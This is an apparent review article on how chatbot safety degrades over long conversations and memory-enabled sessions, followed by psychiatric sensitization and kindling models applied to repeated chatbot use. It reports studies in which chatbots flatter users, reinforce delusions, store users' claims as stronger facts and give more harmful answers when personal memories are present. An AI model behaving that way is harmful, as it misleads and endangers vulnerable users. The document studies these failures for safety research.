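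If the effect of a safety instruction faded during a conversation, repeating the instruction should work better than giving it once. Liu, Zheng and colleagues, in *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, compared the two approaches over 12 turns with nine simulated people. Periodic prompts to stay grounded reduced the chatbot's endorsement of unsupported beliefs by 0.55 points on a scale from −1 to 4, compared with no intervention. But they worked no better than a single safety instruction, and the margin of error makes a difference of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. The pilot is small, and 12 turns may be too few for an instruction's effect to fade.

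### What do developers report?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes tests on long conversations in which users ask for instructions for self-harm or suicide. The company based these conversations on real situations and chose them because they were likely to make its models fail. It estimated that its latest models remained more than 95% reliable, and that the October 2025 version of GPT-5 held up better over long conversations than the version before it.

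OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives only overall scores for delusions and dependence, which may develop more gradually. It reports that the October update raised the share of acceptable replies from 27.3% to 92.6% in conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, and from 50.7% to 97.6% in those about emotional reliance. The test cases were deliberately difficult, so these scores don't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use. They also aren't broken down by conversation length, so they wouldn't show a decline over the course of a conversation.

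OpenAI reported further progress in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026), saying that safe responses in long single conversations had improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI does not give the starting rates, so the 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%, which would leave very different numbers of people at risk.

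These gains are consistent with GPT-5.5's poor result with scattered hints. OpenAI worked on acute danger, whereas Peart and colleagues used hints that fell short of a crisis. They also tested the model without the consumer product's standing instructions and extra safeguards.

Anthropic's results for Claude Fable 5.1 showed that those additions can matter a great deal. SIM-VAIL also tested models without them, so its scores may overstate what users of the finished products encounter.

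According to Peart and colleagues, Anthropic also found that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 56% for Opus 4.1. Like the results for Fable 5.1, these scores are for whole conversations, so they don't show whether the failures came early or late.

As of late 2026, chatbots often become less safe during long conversations, but not always. Developers have reduced this decline when users talk openly about suicide, and some models respond well even to scattered hints. In independent tests, models do worst when users mention distress only in passing, and performance on these cases varies very widely between models.

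### From one conversation to the next

Most of these tests end after 10 to 34 turns, while some real users exchange thousands of messages with a chatbot. Au Yeung and colleagues argue that if 12 turns are enough to produce harmful replies, longer conversations are very likely to be worse. Their data alone don't establish this, and other tests found exceptions. Some SIM-VAIL conversations recovered, and the ratings of Shimgekar and colleagues' comparison group fell over time. However, when models were given chat logs from people who reported psychological harm, those given more of the history failed more often to discourage self-harm, which better supports the argument.

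Even a steep decline in safety within one conversation might not carry over to the next, because a new chat starts without the old context, apart from anything that a memory feature supplies. If the user returns to the old chat instead, its context is restored and the chatbot may still be less safe.

None of the independent tests above includes a second session. OpenAI's May 2026 tests do, with a warning sign in one conversation and a related request in another. OpenAI gave the chatbot short notes on earlier safety concerns and trained it to use them. With GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. These tests do not show whether the chatbot's own behavior gets worse from one session to the next.

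## What changes when a chatbot remembers earlier sessions?

A chatbot with cross-session memory begins each session with notes about the user, so a mistaken belief the user mentions on Monday can shape an answer on Friday even if the user never brings it up again.

### How memory works

The model itself stays the same between sessions, so other software has to save some text and supply it later. Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, divide the process into four steps:

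1. *Extraction.* A language model picks out facts and preferences from a conversation, such as that the user is vegetarian.
2. *Storage.* The software saves them as short notes outside the model.
3. *Retrieval.* When the user sends a new request, the software looks for notes on related subjects.
4. *Injection.* It adds those notes to the context, and the model writes its reply with them in view.

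Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues explain in *PersistBench* (2026) that ChatGPT may write notes after any turn, while Claude writes them at the end of a session. Many current chatbots put the whole list of notes into the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's first message, instead of searching it.

Errors can enter at any step. *FTA-Mem* (2026), which proposes a memory system for emotional conversations, warns that wrong, outdated or over-interpreted notes may persist across sessions. The risk is greatest for guesses about what someone feels or intends, which are often ambiguous.

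### How a belief gets into the notes

*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a personal agent, a chatbot that carries out tasks and keeps its own notes. A user insists that throwing things away is always wrong and describes a keep-everything method called Sentimental Archiving. The agent records this as the user's preference. In a new session, the user asks for a decluttering guide for a client without mentioning the method, but the agent tells the client to catalogue every item under Sentimental Archiving.

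Saved memory could also carry a delusion into later sessions. In a hypothetical case, a man tells a chatbot that he may have found a formula that breaks all encryption. The chatbot saves the note "User discovered a formula that breaks encryption". A week later he asks for help with a letter to a university, and the chatbot drafts one announcing the discovery. To him the letter looks like independent confirmation, although the chatbot got the idea from him.

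Some evidence suggests that chatbots keep delusions going within a conversation. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analysed more than 390,000 messages from the chats of 19 people. The influence of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones did the most to carry delusions through a thread. Memory could extend this influence to new threads, but that is a hypothesis.

Mao and colleagues tested the whole process, from writing a note to using it, with 1,600 tasks, 16 models and two kinds of agent software. Each task began with a five-turn chat in which the user made a questionable claim. The researchers then wiped the conversation and asked three neutral questions in a new session, so the agent's only information about the claim came from its own notes.

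If the agent had saved the claim, its later answers relied on it in 68.1% of runs, compared with 35.6% otherwise. The second figure is well above zero because some questions lead even an agent that has never seen the claim to make the same mistake. The agents chose what to save, so the gap could partly reflect which claims persuaded them. But the gap was still 28.4 points when the researchers compared runs of the same task.

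The agents also tended to make claims sound stronger when they recorded them. In 38.8% of runs, the note gave the claim more authority than the user had given it, for example by turning an opinion into a fact about the user's background. In 25.0%, the note left out that the claim came from the user. A tester who writes the notes by hand will miss these changes, so testing how the agent writes notes takes at least two sessions.

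Notes were hard to undo through conversation. When the user took back the claim in a test of one model, MiniMax-M3, reliance on it in follow-up questions in the same field fell only from 36.3% to 33.6% with one kind of agent software. Asking the agent to correct or delete the note reduced reliance to 30.3%. Someone who stops believing a false claim and tells the chatbot so may therefore still have that belief stored in its notes.

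Newer models did much better overall, but a saved note still more than doubled their failure rate. In the latest generation of four model families, reliance on the claim rose from 16.8% without a saved note to 40.8% with one. For their predecessors, it rose from 47.3% to 75.9%.

### Do saved beliefs make a chatbot more agreeable?

*Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate. Xiang and colleagues tested whether a note alone can cause it. They asked models factual questions, with and without a remembered remark that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a user's recollection from school that the Great Wall is visible from space. These remarks reduced DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy from 56.1% to 40.2%.

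Better retrieval would not solve most of the problem. Xiang and colleagues traced the errors of three memory systems and found that in 61–62% of cases, the system had found the relevant note but the model used it badly. Asking the model "Are you sure?" generally made the results worse.

PersistBench is a set of 500 cases, each with a list of notes and a question. In 200 cases, which test for sycophancy, the question calls for a neutral answer but the notes contain a related belief or claim to expertise. In another 200, the notes are irrelevant to the question. The remaining 100 test whether a model uses a memory when it should. Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 97.8% for sycophancy, 53% for irrelevant notes and 16.5% for useful ones. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate for sycophancy, at 59%.

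These figures greatly overstate how often memory causes trouble in ordinary use. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated search for cases that make models fail, and they counted a case as a failure if any of three replies went wrong. If a model had a one in four chance of erring in each reply, independently of the others, it would fail 58% of the cases. Still, turning memory off substantially reduced sycophancy, so the notes did contribute to it.

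The researchers also placed 150 of the questions at the end of longer conversations and got similar failure rates, so a short test that includes the notes can detect this kind of failure.

A strict filter on the notes reduced sycophancy but made memory almost useless. When models received only notes that closely resembled the question, the sycophancy failure rate fell from 88% to 14%, but the failure rate on cases that required a memory rose from 20% to 97%.

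In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) used real chat histories instead of invented ones. For two weeks, 38 students in the United States used a chatbot for their ordinary questions, asking an average of 90 each. The researchers then asked five models for advice about ten personal conflicts in which an online community had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not hint at wrongdoing.

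| Model | Sycophantic replies with no history | Change with the student's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

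For the first three models, a short profile drawn from the conversations had a much larger effect than the conversations themselves. This may be because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply. Some of the effect was not specific to the user, since unrelated conversations added 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Jain and colleagues built the profiles themselves because they could not test commercial memory features directly.

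### Can harmless memories weaken safety?

A chatbot's notes about a user can cause harm even if they contain no false beliefs. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose notes mentioned a user's hiking trips. The agent mistook a harmful request for a question about campfires and gave detailed instructions, but refused the request when it didn't have the notes.

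PS-Bench tests a model by sending it the same harmful requests with and without memory. The memories come from ten simulated users' everyday conversations about work, hobbies and plans, and the system retrieves three memories for each request. The table gives the percentage of requests that received a harmful answer.

| Model | No memory | Mem0 | A-Mem | MemOS | LD-Agent | MemU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
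| GPT-4o | 14.5 | 27.1 | 24.5 | 28.1 | 28.6 | 29.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1 | 26.8 | 29.7 | 28.7 | 28.1 | 28.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8 | 19.9 | 20.9 | 23.2 | 23.0 | 24.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6 | 14.0 | 22.2 | 18.5 | 15.3 | 20.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0 | 21.4 | 28.6 | 26.2 | 30.9 | 28.7 |

Every memory system tested made all five models less safe, with relative increases from 15.8% to 243.7%. Mem0 reduced safety the least in four of them, which Guo and colleagues attribute to its more abstract notes. For requests about self-harm, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave harmful answers 1% of the time without memory and 20% to 40% with it. These are older models, and the results may not hold for current ones.

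The researchers then added conversations on a single theme, such as money worries, depression or loneliness. Harmful answers increased mainly when the theme matched the request. If the same is true of real users, harm could accumulate through changes in the chatbot's behavior, because someone who has often talked about depression could get less protection on that subject than a new user would.

None of these tests tracks how the effect changes from session to session. PS-Bench always retrieves three memories, and PersistBench supplies between four and sixteen. The results show that a history can make a chatbot less safe, but not that a longer history makes it steadily worse.

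### Sixty sessions and a crisis

Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering Is Not Enough*, ran much longer simulations. They asked people to donate at least six months of chats with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and used the histories of 22 donors, who had a median of 364 sessions. A language model condensed each history into facts about the person's life. The researchers created 1,584 simulated users from the 22 histories by varying the tone of the messages and the user's knowledge of health.

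Each simulated user had 60 sessions with an assistant that kept notes. In two of the three versions, the user went through a crisis at session 30 involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or severe anxiety. In one of these, the user never mentioned the crisis again. In the other, the user came back to it one to three times, sometimes recovering and sometimes stuck, torn or claiming to be fine while showing signs of distress. The third version had no crisis. Running all three versions for each simulated user and each of the three crisis types produced 14,256 simulations.

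The researchers scored the assistant with a framework called CARE (Context-Aware and Readiness-Evaluative), which they developed with three mental health professionals. It places the user in one of four states:

- *Acute*: the user needs help immediately.
- *Settling*: the immediate danger has passed, but the user is still hurting.
- *Open*: the user is ready to think about next steps.
- *Rebuilding*: the user is returning to a routine and getting longer-term help.

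A user moves forward one state after two messages that show progress, and a new crisis returns the user to the acute state. CARE then compares the assistant's advice with the user's state. Breathing exercises suit someone in acute distress, while a course of therapy suits someone who is rebuilding. Advice is *premature* if it suits a later state than the user has reached, unless the user asked for it. It *lags* if it offers only immediate relief to someone who is ready for more.

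To test whether the crisis itself affected the timing, Min and colleagues compared each crisis chat with a calm stretch of the same simulation, matched for topic type, user state and position. Premature advice made up 7.4% of the assistant's advice in crisis chats and 2.3% in calm stretches, and the share was higher in crisis chats for all 22 donors. Well-timed advice was less common in crisis chats, at 80.6% compared with 85.1%.

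The rate of premature advice depends heavily on which advice the researchers counted, so comparing it with the rate in calm stretches is more informative than either rate alone. Premature advice averaged 0.208 across all simulations in which the user never returned to the crisis. Users who were stuck received it nearly twice as often as those who were recovering.

The assistant rarely gave explicitly bad advice (1.8% of sessions), and in 68.9% of sessions it gave at least one response that the clinicians recommended. But it often left out support that they expected. When the user did not mention the crisis again, it did so in 82.7% of sessions for anxiety, 61.4% for self-harm and 59.3% for suicidal thoughts, compared with 66.8%, 38.3% and 30.8% when the user did. Most often, it failed to follow up or help plan the next steps.

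Whether a chatbot should follow up on a crisis from an earlier session is partly a matter of judgement. Min and colleagues point out that a check-in could help prevent a relapse, but could also be an unwelcome reminder to someone who has chosen not to discuss the crisis.

### Why one reply does not reveal bad timing or omissions

Suppose a chatbot writes, "It might help to find a therapist you can see every week." This is sensible advice for someone who has begun to recover and asks what to do next, but it is premature for someone who is still in a panic. A judge model that is given only the reply cannot assess its timing. It also needs information about what has happened to the user since the crisis, which may be spread over several sessions.

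A tester can check the timing of a single reply with a preloaded history, but has to read at least a whole session to find what the chatbot never offered. The clinicians who advised on CARE expected the assistant to recommend outside help at some point after a crisis, but not in every turn. A reply without a referral could therefore be acceptable on its own, but ten in a row would be a failure.

Every simulation in CARE used memory, so CARE does not show that memory caused these problems. It also does not show that the problems grow with use, because the crisis always came at session 30 and we don't know whether the assistant would have handled one any better at session 1. A fair test of either idea would vary only the memory or only the session in which the crisis occurs.

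The study also tested only one assistant model, Gemma 4-31B, with a memory system the researchers built from published accounts of how commercial chatbots remember. They do not claim that the system is equivalent to any particular product. Another model judged the advice, and human annotators agreed with its labels only 70.7% of the time. The same judge scored both crisis chats and calm stretches, so its errors could explain the gap between the two only if it made more errors, or different ones, in crisis chats.

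### Can memory make a chatbot safer?

Memory can also help a chatbot recognise a returning crisis. A question about medication doses may look routine unless the chatbot knows that the user talked about suicide two days earlier. OpenAI designed its safety notes for this purpose, and they improved responses across separate conversations in the company's tests.

These notes are much narrower than ordinary memory. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them, OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they bear on a serious safety concern. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score suggests that some notes contain mistakes, which could lead a chatbot to respond to someone with too much caution or too little.

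OpenAI's approach avoids some of the problems in the other tests, because a short-lived note about a suicide risk is less likely to affect advice on an unrelated subject months later. But it mainly helps the assistant recognize a crisis. In CARE, the assistant often gave advice too early or left out a plan, even after the user had openly described a crisis.

All of these tests measure the chatbot's replies. There is weaker evidence that memory changes users. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a month-long randomised trial in which giving the chatbot memory had mostly null effects, apart from small shifts towards seeing it as a friend and AI as conscious. The participants came from the general population, so the trial does not rule out a larger effect on the few people whose saved notes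 contain a delusion.

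## What do psychiatric models of sensitization and recurrence say?

In 1921 the psychiatrist Emil Kraepelin described how some patients with manic-depressive illness seemed to fall ill more easily each time, as Post and Weiss recount in *The Neurobiology of Treatment-Resistant Mood Disorders*. A loss, or the threat of one, often came before a patient's first episodes. Later episodes tended to start without an obvious cause and after shorter periods of good health. Researchers have since proposed several models of how past stress or illness might make a person more vulnerable. These models suggest what to look for if repeated chatbot use has a similar effect, although they were not designed for that purpose.

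### Kindling in the laboratory

The best-known model comes from experiments on seizures. Goddard (1967), in *Development of Epileptic Seizures through Brain Stimulation at Low Intensity*, reported that weak electrical stimulation of the brain could eventually lead to seizures. Researchers named the effect *kindling*, after the twigs that set a log alight.

Rosen and Schulkin (2022), in *Hyperexcitability*, describe the usual procedure. A researcher stimulates a rodent's amygdala or hippocampus, brain regions important for fear and memory, for about one second. At first the animal only freezes for a moment, and its brain shows a short burst of abnormal electrical activity, called an *afterdischarge*, after the stimulation. The researcher repeats the stimulation at the same current for about two weeks, and the brain reacts more strongly over time. The animal starts to nod its head, then one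 forepaw twitches, and finally it has a full seizure in which it rears up and falls over.

The change lasts, so if the researcher stops and starts again weeks or months later, the seizures resume at the severity they had reached. After more than a hundred daily stimulations, some animals have seizures without any stimulation. Post and Weiss add that the stimulation has to be intermittent. If anything similar happened to chatbot users, one very long session might not have the same effect as many short ones on different days.

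Kindling has fallen out of favour as a model of epilepsy because spontaneous seizures take so long to appear, but researchers still use it to study emotion. Rosen and Schulkin report that even partly kindled animals, which have not yet had a full seizure, become more fearful and defensive between stimulations.

### From seizures to mood disorders

The American psychiatrist Robert Post extended the idea to depression and bipolar disorder in *Transduction of psychosocial stress into the neurobiology of recurrent affective disorder* (1992). He noted that stressful events play a greater role in first episodes than in later ones. To explain this, he proposed that both the events and the episodes leave lasting traces by changing which genes are active in the brain. He concluded that doctors should treat mood disorders early, before episodes become frequent, spontaneous and hard to treat with drugs.

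Post and Weiss limit the comparison, calling kindling "only a conceptual bridge" because nothing a kindled animal does resembles mania or depression and the timescales are very different. The parallel is that the response to the same trigger grows and, in some cases, later occurs without a trigger.

Recurrence rates seem to fit this pattern, but selection could also explain them. Rosen and Schulkin give the chance of another episode of depression as about 50% after the first episode, 70% after the second and 90% after the third. People who were always prone to depression are more likely to have further episodes, so they make up a larger share of each successive group, and the rate would rise even if no episode made the next more likely. The rates also depend on whom researchers count. *Risk factors for relapse and recurrence of depression in adults* (Buckman, Underwood and colleagues, 2018)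 reports that about a third of people in the general population who have one episode have another, compared with over three-quarters of patients in clinical studies.

### Weaker triggers or no triggers?

A kindled animal first needs less stimulation to have a seizure and later may need none. Researchers who applied kindling to depression disagreed about which of these changes to expect. *Life Stress, the "Kindling" Hypothesis, and the Recurrence of Depression* (Monroe and Harkness, 2005) separated them into two models. Under *stress sensitization*, ever smaller events can trigger an episode, while under *stress autonomy*, episodes start regardless of what is happening in the person's life.

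Both models explain why major events, such as a divorce or job loss, come before first episodes more often than before later ones. To tell the models apart, Monroe and Harkness distinguished an event's *impact*, which is how strongly it affects the person when it happens, from its *frequency*, which is how often events of that kind occur before an episode.

Under stress sensitization, losing a job is at least as likely to trigger an episode in someone who has had five as in someone who has had none. But a smaller setback, such as a quarrel, will often trigger the sixth episode before any major event happens. Major events therefore precede episodes less often, even though they keep their full impact. Under stress autonomy, major events also precede episodes less often, but they do lose their impact.

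| | Stress sensitization | Stress autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Impact of a major event as episodes accumulate | Stays high or grows | Shrinks |
| Impact of a minor event | Grows | Does not grow |
| How often a major event precedes an episode | Less often, because a minor event usually comes first | Less often, until it is no more common than at any other time |
| How often a minor event precedes an episode | More often | No more often than at any other time |

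This argument relies on minor events being more common than major ones. In *Stress sensitivity in women* (Gan and Gibb, 2025), the 227 participants reported an average of 0.99 minor events and 0.46 major ones every six months. Minor events are also the better test, because the sensitization and autonomy models make opposite predictions about them. In *Severe and nonsevere events in first onsets versus recurrences of depression*, Stroud, Davila and colleagues (2011) found more support for sensitization than for autonomy in a group of young women.

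### A threshold that falls with each episode

In an invented numerical example of stress sensitization, a person has an episode when the strength of a stressful event reaches their threshold. The threshold starts at 80 and falls by a quarter after each episode, so it is 60 for the second episode and 45 for the third. A quarrel with a strength of 50 is too weak to cause a first or second episode, but it would cause a third.

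Now suppose the person has three stressful events a year, close to the rate that Gan and Gibb found, and that small events are much more common than large ones. The share of events with a strength of at least *s* is *e*<sup>−*s*/20</sup>.

| Episode | Threshold | Share of events strong enough to trigger it | Average wait for such an event | Share of these episodes triggered by an event of 80 or more |
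|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 | 1.8% | 18 years | 100% |
| Second | 60 | 5.0% | 6.7 years | 37% |
| Third | 45 | 10.5% | 3.2 years | 17% |
| Fourth | 34 | 18.5% | 1.8 years | 10% |

The waits get shorter even though the person's life has become no more stressful. In this example, an event of 80 or more triggers an episode whatever the person's history. The last column shows how a researcher could miss this by looking only at what happened before each episode. They would find fewer and fewer major events, and might conclude that such events no longer mattered.

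Extreme sensitization can also look like autonomy. By the tenth episode, the threshold has fallen to 6, and half of the triggering events have a strength below 20. Interviewers who recorded only events of strength 20 or more would find no trigger for half of these episodes.

*Life Stress and the Long-Term Treatment Course of Recurrent Depression* (Monroe, Torres and colleagues, 2006) uses similar reasoning to explain a surprising result in patients who had already had an average of almost seven episodes. Certain minor events predicted another episode in patients taking antidepressants, but the same kind of event did not raise the risk in those who had stopped. Monroe and colleagues suggest that the unmedicated patients were so sensitive that they could become ill with hardly any triggering event. Medication may have raised patients' threshold, so that it again took a noticeable event to make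 them ill.

The example assumes that the threshold never recovers between episodes. Kindled animals stay sensitive for weeks or months, but a person's threshold might rise again during a long period of good health. The intervals between episodes would then shorten less steadily.

### Related models of psychosis, addiction and depression

In 2008, Collip, Myin-Germeys and van Os applied sensitization to psychosis. They proposed that repeated adversity, such as childhood trauma, makes a person's emotions and dopamine system react more strongly to everyday stress. Dopamine is a chemical messenger that helps the brain pick out what matters. If the brain releases too much, a stranger's glance or a line in a song may seem to carry a personal message, and the person may form a delusion to explain it.

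Several findings are consistent with this account. *Stress Sensitivity, Aberrant Salience, and Threat Anticipation in Early Psychosis* reports that people at risk of psychosis reacted more emotionally to minor daily stress than people without that risk. *Psychotomimetic compensation versus sensitization* states that a first psychotic episode can take years to develop, while later ones come on quickly and with few warning signs. But *The Role of Trauma and Stressful Life Events* (Mayo, Corey and colleagues, 2017) found that studies of people at high risk disagreed about recent stressful events, although childhood trauma predicted psychosis in several studies.

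Robinson and Berridge's *incentive sensitization* theory of addiction, first published in 1993, separates "wanting" a drug from liking it. They use "wanting", in quotation marks, to mean a pull towards the drug that need not be a conscious wish. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) explains that repeated use can sensitize the dopamine system of vulnerable people. The drug and anything that reminds them of it then attract them more strongly, but they don't enjoy the drug any more than before.

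Robinson and Berridge also discuss whether the theory applies to behavioural addictions, which involve no drug. A chatbot user with this kind of sensitization might feel a growing urge to open the app whenever the phone buzzed, even if the conversations had become dull. A survey that measured only how much people enjoyed a chatbot would not detect this urge.

The psychologist John Teasdale proposed a cognitive explanation of recurrent depression in 1988. During an episode, a person feels low and thinks in harsh, hopeless ways, and the two become linked in memory. After recovery, ordinary sadness can bring the old thoughts back, and the thoughts deepen the sadness. Each further episode strengthens the link. After a bad day at work, someone who has never been depressed may feel tired and sad, while someone with several past episodes may become convinced that they are a failure.

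In Teasdale's account, the event matters less than the mood and thoughts that follow it. After a bad day, a chatbot could therefore help the user question a harsh thought, or it could agree with the thought and help re-establish the old pattern.

### Does sensitivity come from exposure or from episodes?

Post's 1992 article distinguishes two ways a person could become more sensitive. In *sensitization to exposure*, each stressful experience makes the person more reactive to the next, even if they never fall ill. In *episode sensitization*, the illness itself leaves the person more vulnerable.

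Animal experiments show that exposure to a stressor can be enough to cause sensitization. *Understanding Stress* describes animals whose brain chemistry reacts more readily when they meet a stressor again, and sometimes a completely different one. In kindling, however, the brain has to respond to the electrical stimulation. Racine (1972), in *Modification of seizure activity by electrical stimulation*, found that triggering afterdischarges was critical for seizures to develop.

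Evidence from patients is inconclusive. *The stress sensitization hypothesis*, a small study of bipolar disorder, found that the number of past episodes did not change the effect of stressful events. However, participants who had experienced severe adversity early in life relapsed after less stress than those who had not.

The distinction affects which chatbot users researchers should study. If exposure sensitizes people, the risk could grow in heavy users who have never had a crisis. If only episodes sensitize them, months of uneventful use would not raise the risk in this way, and researchers should most closely follow people who have already had an episode.

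The two explanations can be hard to separate. In the threshold example, suppose each chatbot session also lowers the threshold by 0.1%. After 300 sessions without an episode, a user's threshold has fallen from 80 to 59. Someone who has hardly used a chatbot but has had one episode has a threshold of 60. These two people would react to new stress in almost the same way, so a researcher would need to know both how much each had used chatbots and whether each had experienced an episode.

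Counting sessions may also be too crude. If chatbot use resembled kindling, only sessions that provoked a strong reaction, such as a surge of certainty or a sleepless night, might have a lasting effect. Fifty requests for recipes would then have less lasting effect than one intense conversation about a secret mission.

### What would sensitization look like in chatbot users?

Kindling in chatbot users remains a hypothesis that no published study appears to have tested, but the models suggest four testable predictions. An *episode* here means a distinct period of illness or crisis, such as a period of delusions, depression or suicidal thoughts.

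1. *The trigger threshold falls.* A later delusion might need only a single flattering reply.
2. *The intervals between episodes get shorter*, even if the person uses the chatbot no more than before.
3. *The sensitivity outlasts a washout*, which is a period without exposure. A user who gives up chatbots for two months would still be more reactive than before they first used one.
4. *The response is stronger on rechallenge*, meaning renewed exposure after a washout. Symptoms would return sooner, or more severely, than they appeared the first time.

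These predictions resemble a list of parallels between mood disorders, kindling and sensitization that the American College of Neuropsychopharmacology published in 2000 with Post and Weiss's chapter. According to the list, an early stressor may have no visible effect but still lead to a stronger reaction on re-exposure, and later episodes may start more rapidly.

To test the first prediction, researchers have to keep the exposure the same. Kindling experiments use constant stimulation, so any change in the response must come from the animal. A chatbot's behaviour can change from session to session, especially if it has memory, so researchers could switch memory off and show participants the same prepared replies early and late in the study.

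Shorter intervals between episodes are weaker evidence of sensitization, because the person may have had more stressful events to react to. In *stress generation*, someone's existing problems create new stressful events. For example, a user who stays up all night talking to a chatbot may argue with their partner and perform badly at work. Their episodes could then become more frequent even if their threshold for an episode had not changed. Ćavar Mišković, Ribar and colleagues (2025), in *Stress and Internalizing Problems in Adolescents*, point out that stress generation and sensitization can reinforce each other, although their study of 1,618 students found no support for either effect.

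Researchers would also have to decide when one episode ends and the next begins. Buckman and colleagues distinguish a *relapse*, the return of symptoms from the same episode, from a *recurrence*, a new episode after recovery. Some researchers require eight weeks of good health before they count a recovery, and others require four months. Buckman and colleagues suspect that even four months may be too short. If a user's delusion returns two weeks after it seemed to fade, it may never have gone away, so researchers could learn little about sensitization from the short interval.

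The third prediction is easy to miss because a sensitized person may seem well during a washout. A kindled animal usually has no seizures between stimulations, so researchers discover that it is still sensitive only when they stimulate it again. A study that ended with a symptom questionnaire after a month without chatbots could therefore find nothing wrong in someone who would relapse on the first evening they used one again.

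A rechallenge may also give different results in different settings. Post and Weiss describe experiments in which rats became more sensitive to repeated doses of cocaine. In some, the rats reacted more strongly only if they received the later dose in the same place as the earlier ones. When the doses were higher and continued for longer, some of the sensitivity also appeared in other places. A former user might similarly react strongly to the familiar app, with its old name and voice, but not to an unfamiliar chatbot in a laboratory.

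### What does habituation predict instead?

Habituation leads to the opposite predictions for repeated exposure. Users would need ever stronger praise to have the same reaction they had at first. If that reaction contributed to episodes, then episodes would become less likely and further apart with continued use.

A habituated response usually recovers at least partly after a washout, which can make habituation look like sensitization. Suppose a user rates the thrill of a chatbot's praise as 8 out of 10 in the first session and 3 in the last session before a month-long break, then 7 after the break. A researcher who compared only the ratings just before and after the break would see a much stronger response on rechallenge. But the response is slightly weaker than it was in the first session, and it would probably fade again within a few sessions. A study of sensitization therefore needs a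 measurement from the beginning of use, so it cannot rely on recruiting people who are already regular users.

Habituation isn't always good for safety. Users may get used to a chatbot's warnings as well as its praise. Someone who stopped to think when they first saw a helpline number may no longer read it by the tenth week. Someone who no longer gets much from ordinary conversations may also look for more intense ones.

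Both processes could occur in the same person, who might open the app more often while enjoying it less. Researchers would need to measure the urge to use the chatbot, the enjoyment of it and any symptoms separately, since an average of the three could stay flat while each changed.

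## How well have those models held up?

The more episodes of depression people have had, the more likely they are to have another, and the less often a major event precedes it. Researchers have found both patterns many times but disagree about the cause. *Scarring* is the idea that an episode does psychological or biological damage that makes the next one more likely. *The association between the number of previous episodes and modifiable vulnerability factors* sets out the rival explanation, that some people were already more vulnerable before their first episode. Because sensitization requires something like scarring, much of the research has tried to distinguish between the two explanations.

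### Are later episodes less tied to major events?

Stroud, Davila and Moyer (2008) pooled 13 studies in *The Relationship Between Stress and Depression in First Onsets Versus Recurrences* and found that severe events came before first episodes more often than before recurrences, as Post had predicted. The difference seemed clearest among patients and weaker in women and younger people, though 13 studies are too few to settle these comparisons.

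Studies of patients can mislead because people with a first depression may see a doctor only after an obvious crisis, while people who recognise the symptoms may see one without any crisis. Kendler, Thornton and Gardner (2000), in *Stressful Life Events and Previous Episodes in the Etiology of Major Depression*, avoided this problem by recruiting 2,395 female twins from a population register in Virginia. They interviewed the women up to four times over nine years. At each interview, the women reported the month when any depression in the past year began and the month of any stressful event of 15 kinds, such as divorce, assault or a death in the family. The main analyses covered about 100,000 months of the women's lives.

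For women with no previous episode of depression, the odds of becoming depressed were 9.4 times as high in a month with a stressful event as in a month without one, compared with two to three times as high for women with five to eight previous episodes. In a statistical model that allowed for age and genetic risk, the link between stressful events and depression weakened by about 13% with each episode up to the ninth, and by about 1% per episode after that.

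This does not mean that a divorce does less harm to someone who has often been depressed. The table shows the odds of becoming depressed in a given month, calculated from the model's odds ratios, relative to those of a woman with no previous episodes and no event that month.

| Previous episodes | Odds without an event | Odds with an event | Ratio between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
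| 3 | 3.0 | 13 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 9.3 | 26 | 2.8 |
| 9 | 28 | 52 | 1.8 |

The ratio falls because depression without a recorded event becomes much more common. The odds of depression with an event still rise eightfold, which is hard to reconcile with the strict form of stress autonomy, in which events stop mattering. But the study can't show what, if anything, set off the episodes without a recorded event. They may have had no trigger, or one too minor or personal to be on the researchers' list.

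Kendler and colleagues also checked whether the women themselves had changed. The link between events and depression weakened by 12% per episode across all the women, and by 11% when the researchers compared each woman only with herself at other times. A mixture of hardy and vulnerable women could not easily produce the second result, so it is some of the best evidence that a person's response to stress changes as episodes accumulate. The pattern also held when the researchers counted only events that the woman was unlikely to have caused. However, all the women were white, and their counts of past episodes were unreliable, correlating at only 0.48 with the answers they gave when interviewers asked again a short time later.

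Minor events provide a more direct test of sensitization. Gan and Gibb followed women with recurrent depression, one past episode or none, and interviewed them every six months for two years. Depressive symptoms rose by similar amounts in all three groups after major events, but only in the women with recurrent depression after minor events. Stress sensitization predicts this pattern, but these women may have reacted strongly to minor events before they first became depressed. The single-episode group also had only 38 women, so the study could have missed a modest effect there.

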